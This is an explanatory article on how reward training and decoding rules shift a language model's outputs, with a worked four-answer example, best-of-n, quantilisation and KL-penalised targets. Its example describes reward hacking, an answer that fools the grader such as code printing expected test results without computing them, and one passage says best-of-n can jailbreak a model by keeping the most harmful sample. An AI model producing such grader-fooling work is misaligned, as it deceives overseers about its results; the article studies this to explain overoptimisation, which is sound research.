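# From most probable to most valuable: what reinforcement learning does to a language model's outputs and risks

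## Two ways to train a language model: predicting text and earning reward

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the start of a sentence, it produces a probability for every possible continuation, and it writes text by drawing from those probabilities one piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on language models. Their developers train them in two ways. First they adjust the model so that it gives high probability to an enormous body of existing text, much of it written by people. Later they have the model write its own answers, score those answers, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The second method is called reinforcement learning (RL), and the score is called the reward.

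Predicting text and earning reward both change the model's probabilities, but towards different targets. Training on prediction makes an output more probable when text like it is common in the training data, while training on reward makes it more probable when it receives a high score. A common answer may be a poor one, and a high-scoring answer may be worthless if the scoring is faulty, so it matters which objective shaped a model and how strongly.

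### Probability, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Most are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each token from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text is then a product:

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens, $x_{<t}$ is everything before token $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If an answer has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the whole answer has probability 0.36. Long texts have tiny probabilities (500 tokens at 0.9 each give roughly 1 in $10^{23}$). This is one reason to work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

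Likelihood training looks for the $\theta$ that makes this sum as large as possible over the training text $D$:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The training objective sums the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to each token of the training text. A token given a probability of 0.9 contributes about −0.1 and one given 0.01 contributes about −4.6, so the largest losses come from tokens to which the model gave very low probability. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how developers use this objective twice, first in pretraining on raw text and then in supervised fine-tuning on selected answers to prompts. During fine-tuning, the sum usually leaves out the prompt's tokens, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), so the model learns to produce the responses and not the users'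 questions. A model that has had no fine-tuning is called a base model.

### Sampling, temperature, entropy and KL divergence

A program generates text by drawing a token from the model's probabilities, appending it, and repeating. By the product rule above, the chance of generating a particular complete answer equals the model's overall probability for that answer. Suppose, unrealistically, that a base model has only four possible answers to some prompt: A with probability 0.60, B with 0.30, C with 0.09 and D with 0.01. A hundred samples will then contain about sixty copies of A and perhaps one of D.

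Temperature, written $\tau$, is a setting that makes sampling more or less adventurous without any retraining. It raises each probability to a power and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_\tau(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_u p(u)^{1/\tau}}$$

Setting $\tau = 1$ leaves the probabilities unchanged. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the probability of the most probable option approaches 1, while values of $\tau$ above 1 make the probabilities more equal. If we treat each of the four answers as a single option, setting $\tau = 0.5$ raises the probability of A to 0.79 and lowers that of C to below 0.02.

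In practice the program applies temperature to each token separately, so lowering the temperature can make the most probable whole answer rarer. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give an example with two-token answers. The answers *ab*, *ba* and *bb* have weights of 40, 25 and 25, so *ab* is the most likely, at 44%. Squaring the weights of the whole answers would raise *ab* to 56%. Token-by-token sampling at $\tau = 0.5$ instead squares the first-token weights, 40 for *a* and 50 for *b*, and *ab* falls to 39%. The first step favours *b* because its two continuations together outweigh *ab*, even though each is less likely than *ab*.

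Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. Using natural logarithms, it is 1.39 for four equally likely answers, 0.93 for the four answers above, and 0.58 for the same four at $\tau = 0.5$.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

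The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree everywhere, and its value depends on their order. Let $q$ be the four-answer distribution and let $p$ put all its probability on D. Then $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$ is $\log(1/0.01)$, about 4.6, but $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$ is infinite because $p$ assigns zero probability to answers that $q$ produces 99% of the time. During reward training, developers commonly use the first order, with the model being trained first and a fixed reference model second, to penalise the model for drifting from the reference.

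### Policy, reward and grader

Reinforcement learning's vocabulary comes from games and control problems. An agent takes actions in an environment, and its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action. Wolfe, in an online overview of RL for language models, treats the language model itself as the policy, the prompt as the starting state, and either one token or the complete answer as an action. Treating the complete answer as the action is often more natural, because the reward usually arrives only when the answer is finished. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is then the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the same quantity as before under a new name.

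The reward $r(x, y)$ is a number attached to an answer, and the grader is whatever assigns it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grader is usually a reward model, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is a program that compares a mathematical result with the known solution, say, or runs a piece of code against tests. The two share one objective and differ only in where the reward comes from, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out. Leaving aside the penalty for drift, that objective is the average reward of the model's own outputs:

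$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x, y)\,]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from a training set and answers $y$ that the model samples. For a single prompt, this average is the sum of each answer's probability times its reward. Nobody can list every possible answer, so training alternates between two steps. First, the model generates a batch of answers and the grader scores them. Then an algorithm adjusts $\theta$ to raise the average.

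A reward stands in for what the designers care about, which we can call the true worth of an answer. We can now give each of the four answers all three numbers.

| Answer | Probability under the base model | Reward from the grader | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |

Answer A is the most probable, C is the most worthwhile, and D earns the most reward because it fools the grader. If the prompt asked for a program and the grader were a test suite, D might be code that prints the expected results without computing them.

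This grader looks excellent on the base model's own samples because it is wrong about one answer in a hundred. The average reward is 0.361 and the average true worth is 0.351. A policy that always gave C would score 0.9 on both, while one that always gave D would have a perfect average reward of 1.0 and a true worth of zero.

### Where the two objectives differ

The two formulas average over different texts. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* that supervised fine-tuning trains on prompts paired with expert answers, while RL updates the model from its own generations. In likelihood training, the model always predicts the next token of somebody else's text. When it later generates text, it must continue from its own tokens, including any mistakes, and Jiang and colleagues note that such errors can compound. RL trains the model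 on the text it produces, but it "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes" (*What Broke & Why*, 2026). If the base model never produced C, rewarding C would have no effect.

Some evidence suggests that this limit matters in practice. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), *OctoThinker* applied one RL recipe to two families of open models, and the recipe produced strong gains in reasoning on Qwen but failed on Llama. The guide attributes the difference to whether the starting model already showed self-correction that RL could reinforce, rather than to size or architecture.

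The two objectives are mathematically closer than they look, since Jiang and colleagues show that supervised fine-tuning can be written as a special case of RL. The model samples its own answers, and an exact copy of the training answer earns a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, while any other answer earns zero. The average update is then the same as the supervised one. If the training answer were C, the model would earn a reward of about 11 in 9 samples out of 100. This reward is odd because it changes whenever the model's probabilities change and otherwise depends only on whether the sample is a copy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) makes a similar point at the token level, which is that supervised fine-tuning, read as RL, treats every token of the training text as equally good.

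Under the likelihood objective, the loss on a token depends only on its probability, so a model that puts too much probability on a wrong date may be penalized no more than one that puts too much on a harmless synonym. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) gives this as one reason to move away from pure likelihood training. Another is that the objective pushes the model to imitate all the human demonstrations, including careless ones. A reward can separate serious mistakes from trivial ones if the grader can, but a single number for a whole answer does not show which part of it went wrong.

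Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested the change from predicting text to earning reward on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned models on human-written summaries, trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of summaries, and then used RL to train the models against that reward model. Judges preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained on likelihood alone. Between two models with 6.7 billion parameters, one trained each way, differences in summary length explained about a third of the gap in preference. The larger feedback-trained model's preference rate against the human-written summaries was still about 65% after correcting for length. The test measured human preference, which is what the reward model had learned to predict.

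The objectives also disagree about whether there is one best output. For likelihood training there is not. The average log-probability of the training text splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[\log P_\theta(x)] = -H(D) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D \,\|\, P_\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the distribution the training text comes from. Its entropy is fixed, so the model can only improve by reducing the KL divergence, and it is optimal when it matches $D$ exactly. If people answer a prompt in four ways, 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of the time, the ideal predictor gives those answers the same probabilities.

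The reward objective on its own has a very different optimum, which puts all the probability on the highest-reward output, or on the tied outputs if several share first place (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). In the table that output is D. A better grader would not prevent this collapse. If D's reward fell to zero, the optimum would be to answer C every time, and the entropy would still be zero. Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even in tasks such as translation, where a single best answer might seem enough. The distribution carries information about the model's uncertainty, and methods that draw many samples often beat the single most probable output. They conclude that the reward objective treats a language model as a rule for choosing the best action, although the model also represents a varied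 body of text.

### The usual order of training

Most developers use both objectives, one after the other. Pretraining comes first and uses trillions of tokens (7.1 trillion for the open model in the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026)). Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the resulting base model the question-and-answer format, RLHF trains it towards answers that people prefer, and RLVR trains it on problems with checkable solutions. According to Lambert, the recipe for Tülu 3, an open model from 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs and only about ten thousand checkable prompts. This sequence is a convention, and some developers change it. The *Rufus-Air* (2026) recipe runs RL on reasoning, coding and agent tasks first and keeps RLHF for the end, to shape open-ended answers that no program can verify. The *Mellum2 Technical Report*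 (2026) explains that Mellum 2's developers chose RLVR over RLHF because a program could check every prompt they had. In production the stages tend to repeat, with fresh preference data and new reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). RL began as a small part of the total computation. For DeepSeek R1, the reasoning model that popularised RLVR in 2025, RL took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining. That share has grown quickly since, according to the RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's book.

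## Why the most probable output is often poor, and how to select a better one

A language model trained on likelihood normally samples its output, although people often describe it as returning the most probable continuation of a text. When the text is long, sampling almost never produces the single most probable output. Finding that output takes a deliberate search, and researchers who searched for it often found text much worse than an ordinary sample.

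### Searching for the most probable text

A decoding rule, such as sampling, turns a model's probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Beam search, long the standard in machine translation, keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token and retains the most probable results. Both can miss the most probable whole text, because a highly probable first token may lead only to less probable continuations.

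Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that always finds a model's most probable translation. Each added token lowers the probability of a partial translation, so the search could drop one once its probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences, using a neural network trained to translate into German. For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string. On BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation, the exact search got 2.1, while beam search with ten partial translations got 30.3. Beam search's output was usable because it failed to find the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences. A larger and better network still gave the empty string the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

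Suppose a good translation has 25 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.7. The whole translation then has a probability of about 1 in 7,500. An empty translation with a probability of 1 in 5,000 is more probable, yet sampling from the model would produce it only about once in 5,000 attempts. Good translations together have nearly all the probability, but it is spread over thousands of wordings.

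Training choices made the problem worse. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) points out that the training data contained no empty translations, and traces part of the effect to label smoothing, a common technique that keeps the model from becoming fully confident. It takes about 0.05 off the probability of each correct token. If forty tokens each fall from nearly 1 to 0.95, the probability of the whole translation falls to 0.13, while an empty translation takes this reduction only once, on its end marker.

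Forbidding empty output did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, the search returned many that were only slightly longer than the minimum. When they instead fixed the length to that of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search, on the roughly half of the test set where they could compare the two. So probability was a fair guide to quality among translations of the right length, but a very bad one when the translations differed in length.

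In open-ended writing, which leaves more freedom than translation, searching for the most probable text often produces repetition. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from that year, continue 5,000 web passages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase repeated at least three times. Greedy decoding produced such loops in 73.66% of cases and beam search with sixteen partial texts in 28.94%, compared with 0.28% for human text. Each repetition of a phrase made the next one more probable, so loops were hard to leave. With sixty-four or more partial texts, beam search tended to stop immediately, much as in translation.

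The same experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step. Under the model, human text had a perplexity of 12.38 and beam-search text 1.48, so human text was far less predictable. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is a property of language itself, since speakers avoid stating the obvious. If they are right, a better predictor would not solve the problem, because accurate probabilities would still make ordinary human writing much less likely than the most probable text.

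### Nucleus sampling

Plain sampling had the opposite fault, producing text that often made little sense and had a perplexity of 22.73, well above the human figure. A perfect predictor's samples would have the same perplexity as human text, so the difference comes from the model's errors. GPT-2 gave slightly too much probability to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens. If the chance of drawing a bad token is 1% at each step, about 87% of 200-token passages will contain at least one, and the model must then continue from it.

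Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. At each step the program ranks the tokens by probability and keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ whose total reaches a chosen level $p$:

$$\sum_{v \in V^{(p)}} P(v \mid x_{<t}) \ge p$$

Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold $p$, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and samples from them. The set may contain only one or two tokens when the next word is nearly certain, and hundreds when many words would fit. With $p = 0.95$, GPT-2's text had a perplexity of 13.13, and only 0.36% of passages ended in loops. On a measure that combines human ratings with diversity, nucleus sampling scored 0.97, compared with 0.67 for plain sampling.

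*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a partial justification for discarding tokens below some probability threshold. It proved that doing so can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text. The justification is partial because a token that could occur may still be a poor choice.

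In the four-answer example, if each answer is treated as a single option, nucleus sampling with $p = 0.95$ keeps A, B and C and removes D, the worthless answer that fools the grader. With $p = 0.9$ it also removes C, the best answer of the four. C and D are both improbable, and nucleus sampling selects answers by probability alone, without taking their value into account.

The error rates above date from 2019 and come from models with no training on reward, so they do not show how often a current assistant's most probable answer would be empty or repetitive. The arithmetic still applies to any model that spreads its probability over many acceptable wordings. The problem is smaller when a prompt has essentially one answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, looked for high-probability responses from Gemma 9B IT, an open Google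 model, and found that the top response to prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" held a large share of the probability. On reasoning problems, researchers have even improved results by sampling from a sharpened base model, which gives extra weight to likelier whole answers. High probability is therefore sometimes a useful sign of quality, but it is not the same as quality, and a program can also select for quality directly.

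### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

One way to do so uses the model's own samples as the standard. The program draws $N$ outputs $y_1, \ldots, y_N$ and picks the candidate that is most useful on average if any of those outputs might be the right one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} u(y, y_j)$$

The utility $u(y, y_j)$ measures how good $y$ would be if $y_j$ were correct. In translation, it might be the overlap in wording between the two. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) describes the rule in terms of expected loss, hence the name minimum Bayes risk decoding, and credits it to Kumar and Byrne (2004).

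This rule avoids the empty translation. If a model gives the empty string a probability of 10% and ninety good wordings 1% each, the empty string is ten times as probable as any other output. Its expected overlap is only 0.10, because it matches nothing except itself. Suppose any two good wordings share half their words. Although they split the probability between them, their overlap raises each other's scores, so each one gets 0.01 for matching itself and 0.89 × 0.5 for its overlap with the others, or 0.455 in all.

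The output this rule selects depends on the utility $u$. If $u$ is 1 for identical outputs and 0 otherwise, the rule picks the most common output, which is A in the four-answer example. A utility based on word overlap can instead give a very high score to a translation that drops the word "not", because it still shares nearly all its words with the correct translations.

Another limit of the rule is that, with free text, the program can choose only among the candidates it has drawn. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* shows that when answers have a simpler structure, a program can often compute the best answer directly, even if the model never produced it. For numbers under squared error, that answer is the average. In both cases the program scores answers using the model's own distribution, so a rare but excellent answer that resembles none of the others will not be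 chosen.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers from the unchanged model, scores each one with a grader, and returns the answer with the highest reward. Because the grader applies a standard from outside the model, this method can select a rare answer if it appears among the samples.

Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities that result, assuming that no two different answers have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one sample from the model scores no higher than $y$, and let $F^-(y)$ be the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then:

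$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

The first term is the chance that all $n$ samples score no higher than $y$. The second is the chance that they all score lower than $y$, and we subtract it because $y is not among the samples in those cases. For answer B in the four-answer example, $F$ is 0.9 and $F^-$ is 0.6, so with $n = 4$ the probability of selecting B is $0.9^4 - 0.6^4$, or 52.7%. The same calculation gives 13.0% for A, 30.4% for C and 3.9% for D. Selection raises the average reward from 0.361 to 0.603 and the average true worth from 0.351 to 0.563 without changing the model.

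For years, researchers measured how far the output had moved from the base model by using the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper bound. For $n = 4$ it gives 0.64, while the actual divergence in this example is 0.52.

To see why, we can lay the answers along a line from 0 to 1 in order of reward, giving each a segment as long as its probability. Sampling an answer is then like picking a random point, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of $n$ points. The formula gives the exact divergence between the distribution of the rightmost point's position and that of a single random point. But the output shows only which segment the point fell in, so some of that divergence is lost. When every segment is tiny, as with long answers that the model would hardly ever produce twice, little is lost and the formula is nearly right.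 When a few answers hold most of the probability, the error can grow without limit as $n$ increases. With two equally likely answers, for example, the formula's value keeps growing, but the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69.

Studies that used the formula overstated how far best-of-n was from the base model. A second bound is that the grader scores best-of-n above a fresh sample from the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, since the fresh sample is as likely as any of the other $n$ draws to score highest. For $n = 4$ the bound is 80%, and the figure in the four-answer example is 76%, counting ties as half a win.

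All of these figures assume that the grader is accurate. Increasing $n$ also makes it more likely that the samples include D, which the rule always picks when it is present. Average true worth in the example peaks at 0.69 when $n = 16$. At $n = 100$, the chance of returning D is 63%, the average reward is 0.96, and the average true worth is 0.33, which is lower than with no selection. Raising the reward past the point where true worth begins to fall is called overoptimisation, and it happens here without any training on reward.

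### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a rule called a quantiliser with this danger in mind. It ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution, in proportion to their base probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) suggests using a base distribution of actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A language model trained on human text is a natural source of a similar distribution.

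The guarantee follows in two steps. The quantiliser keeps some answers and divides their probabilities by $q$, so no answer becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as before. Now let $c(y)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of or measured. Its average is a sum of probabilities times costs, and no term in that sum has grown by more than $1/q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantiliser}}[c(y)] \le \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c(y)]$$

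With $q = 0.1$, the top tenth of the four-answer distribution consists of D (1%) and C (9%). The quantiliser returns C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time. D is now exactly ten times as likely as before, the maximum the bound allows. With $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser would return D every time.

Best-of-n has a similar limit, because the chance that a given answer appears among $n$ samples is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in one. Best-of-10 and a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ therefore have the same worst case, a tenfold increase in an answer's probability, but they distribute the increases differently across answers.

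| Rule | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Average true worth | KL from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Best-of-4 | 13.0% | 52.7% | 30.4% | 3.9% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Best-of-10 | 0.6% | 34.3% | 55.6% | 9.6% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-100 | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 63.4% | 0.96 | 0.33 | 3.14 |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 2.30 |

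The quantiliser gets more reward than best-of-10 for the same tenfold limit, and Taylor proved that no other rule with that limit can do better. But it moves further from the base model in KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues studied a similar rule that keeps drawing answers until one reaches a set reward. With a threshold of 0.9 in this example, it matches the quantiliser exactly and takes ten draws on average. They found that best-of-n wins more often for a given KL divergence, while the threshold rule raises reward more for a given amount of computation. Which rule looks more cautious depends on whether the concern is the largest increase in any one answer's probability or the overall shift from the base model.

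The cost bound is relative to the base distribution, so it gives little reassurance if that distribution is itself dangerous. If one base sample in a thousand is catastrophic, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ may produce a catastrophe as often as one time in ten. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated decisions. The limit applies to each decision separately and the factors multiply, so three decisions in a row at $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence a thousand times as likely as it was under the base distribution. For a language model, this is a reason to quantilise whole answers rather than individual tokens.

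A quantiliser's guarantee also depends on the direction of the grader's errors. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that the guarantee is best when the reward can overstate an action's worth by any amount but understate it only by a limited amount. If the reward may also miss large benefits, the guarantee disappears. Ordinary behaviour might then look harmless on average because hidden benefits offset hidden harms, and selection could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

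Carey also tested quantilising on three simulated control tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a one-legged hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. Carey built approximate quantilisers by training networks to imitate only the highest-scoring human demonstrations. These did better by the true standard than the reinforcement learning agents on all three tasks. The strictest quantiliser, with $q = 0.01$, also clearly beat plain imitation of all the demonstrations on the hopping task. On the other two tasks, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, and one of these was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The results support quantilising over maximising a bad reward, but much less strongly support quantilising over leaving the base distribution alone.

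### Steering an unchanged model

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, best-of-n and quantilisation all choose among finished answers, but a grader can also guide the model as it writes. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to estimate, from a partial answer, the reward that the finished answer would earn. At each step, their program makes tokens with high estimates more likely and the rest less likely, without changing the language model's weights. They proved that, if the estimates are accurate, this method samples from the optimal policy for a token-level version of the objective used in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. A variant draws several short blocks of text and keeps the one with the highest estimate before continuing. It matched the reward of ordinary best-of-n with up to ten times fewer candidates.

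Mudgal and colleagues limited their comparisons to KL divergences below 10, because earlier work had found strong signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point. They applied the limit both to trained models and to frozen models whose outputs were selected. Freezing a model does not protect against a grader that rewards the wrong thing, and some people choose such a grader on purpose. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n is an effective way to jailbreak a model, or get output its safety training was meant to prevent. An attacker draws many responses and keeps the one that scores highest for harm.

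Reinforcement learning moves the selection into training. Best-of-n has to generate $n$ answers for every prompt, and switching off the grader restores the original model. Developers can also train a model to imitate the highest-scoring answers, as Meta did with best-of-n outputs for Llama 2, so that a single sample is more likely to be good. The model's probabilities then incorporate the preference for high reward, along with any mistakes the grader made.

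## The distribution that reward training with a KL penalty aims at

How much of the grader's preference a model takes on depends on what the training objective includes besides reward. If the objective is average reward alone, the optimum in the four-answer example puts all the probability on D, the answer that fools the grader. When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, many outputs tie for the top reward, so there is no single optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that a model gets a perfect average whether it repeats one correct answer or spreads its probability over every correct answer, so nothing in the objective favours the more varied model.

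The usual remedy is to penalise the model for departing from a fixed reference model, typically the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a single prompt, the objective becomes:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Each unit of KL divergence subtracts $\beta$ units of reward. Korbak and colleagues show that the penalty amounts to changing an output's reward to $r(y) - \beta \log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))$. This adjusted reward falls as the model makes the output more likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training raised D from 1% to 50%, its adjusted reward would fall from 1.0 to 0.61. C, still at 9%, would have an adjusted reward of 0.9, so the model could improve by moving probability from D to C. At the optimum, all four answers have the same adjusted reward and no such move helps.

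### Deriving the optimum

The optimum has an exact formula, and the derivation needs only the definition of KL divergence. We begin by writing the objective as one sum over outputs:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Next we take out a factor of $-\beta$ and move the reward inside the logarithm, using the fact that $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$:

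$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)}$$

This looks like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator do not sum to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z$ turns them into a distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

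Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, so maximising penalised reward is the same as minimising the KL divergence in the second term, from the policy to $\pi^*$, which we call the target. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

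### The target for the four answers

To find the target, we multiply each answer's reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescale. At $\beta = 0.1$, C has a weight of $0.09 \times e^{9}$, about 729, out of a total of about 998.

| β | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 49.7% | 33.5% | 15.0% | 1.8% | 0.42 | 0.03 |
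| 0.1 | 0.4% | 4.5% | 73.0% | 22.1% | 0.90 | 2.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 54.9% | 45.1% | 0.94 | 2.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 1.00 | 4.60 |

As $\beta$ falls, probability moves first from the common answers to C and then from C to D. For each $\beta$, no other distribution with the same average reward as the target has a smaller divergence from the reference model. For instance, best-of-4 has an average reward of 0.60 at a divergence of 0.52, while the target for $\beta = 0.3$ has an average reward of 0.61 at a divergence of 0.44.

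Comparing two outputs makes the pattern easier to see, because $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} \exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}\right)$$

D starts out nine times rarer than C and has 0.1 more reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, the extra reward multiplies D's odds relative to C by $e$, about 2.7, so D is still less likely than C. The two answers are equally likely when $\beta$ is $0.1/\log 9$, or about 0.046, and D is more likely below that. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) uses this calculation to predict where a policy's preference will switch from a common output to a rarer one with higher reward.

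The target depends on the reward and $\beta$ only through their ratio, so the value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the rewards. The effect of a given $\beta$ also depends on the reference model. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, Dymetman calculates that the target is right 90% of the time at $\beta = 0.23$ if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.45$ if it is right half the time.

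The target is simple when answers are rewarded only as right or wrong. Suppose a checker passes C and D and fails A and B. C and D then have equal rewards, so they keep their ratio of nine to one at every $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the target approaches 90% C and 10% D, which is the reference model with the failing answers removed. Dymetman proves that this filtered model is the closest to the reference in KL divergence among distributions that contain only passing answers. It is also the quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ from the previous section.

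### The reference model as prior, the reward as evidence

The target has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling. Korbak and colleagues read the reference model as the prior and $\exp(r/\beta)$ as the evidence. The target is then the posterior, the updated belief about what the text should be.

The evidence term has to be a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. Subtracting the highest reward from all the rewards ensures this and leaves the target unchanged. At $\beta = 0.1$ the terms become 0.0003 for A, 0.007 for B, 0.37 for C and 1 for D. Suppose we draw 1,000 answers from the reference model and keep each with probability equal to its evidence term. On average we would keep 0.2 copies of A, 2 of B, 33 of C and all 10 of D. C makes up 73% of the answers we keep and D makes up 22%, as in the table.

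In some cases the Bayesian reading is literal. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and $\beta = 1$, the target is the reference model's distribution over texts given that they are inoffensive. Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to separate the choice of which distribution a model should have from the choice of how to approximate it. Describing training in terms of reward obscures this distinction, and a project can fail at either choice. They argue that the method works because it matches a distribution, rather than because it maximises reward. Pure reward maximisation degrades the text, while a related method that matches a target distribution but is not equivalent to RL gets comparable results.

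The argument justifies the form of the penalty better than it justifies the reward. The designers stipulate that $\exp(r/\beta)$ is evidence, without any observation that makes it so. In the example, the strongest evidence favours D, which is worthless, and nothing in the calculation reveals the error. The designers also choose $\beta$, which sets how much weight the evidence gets relative to the prior. A poor prior causes trouble too, since if the reference model often produces harmful text, it takes strong evidence to overcome that tendency.

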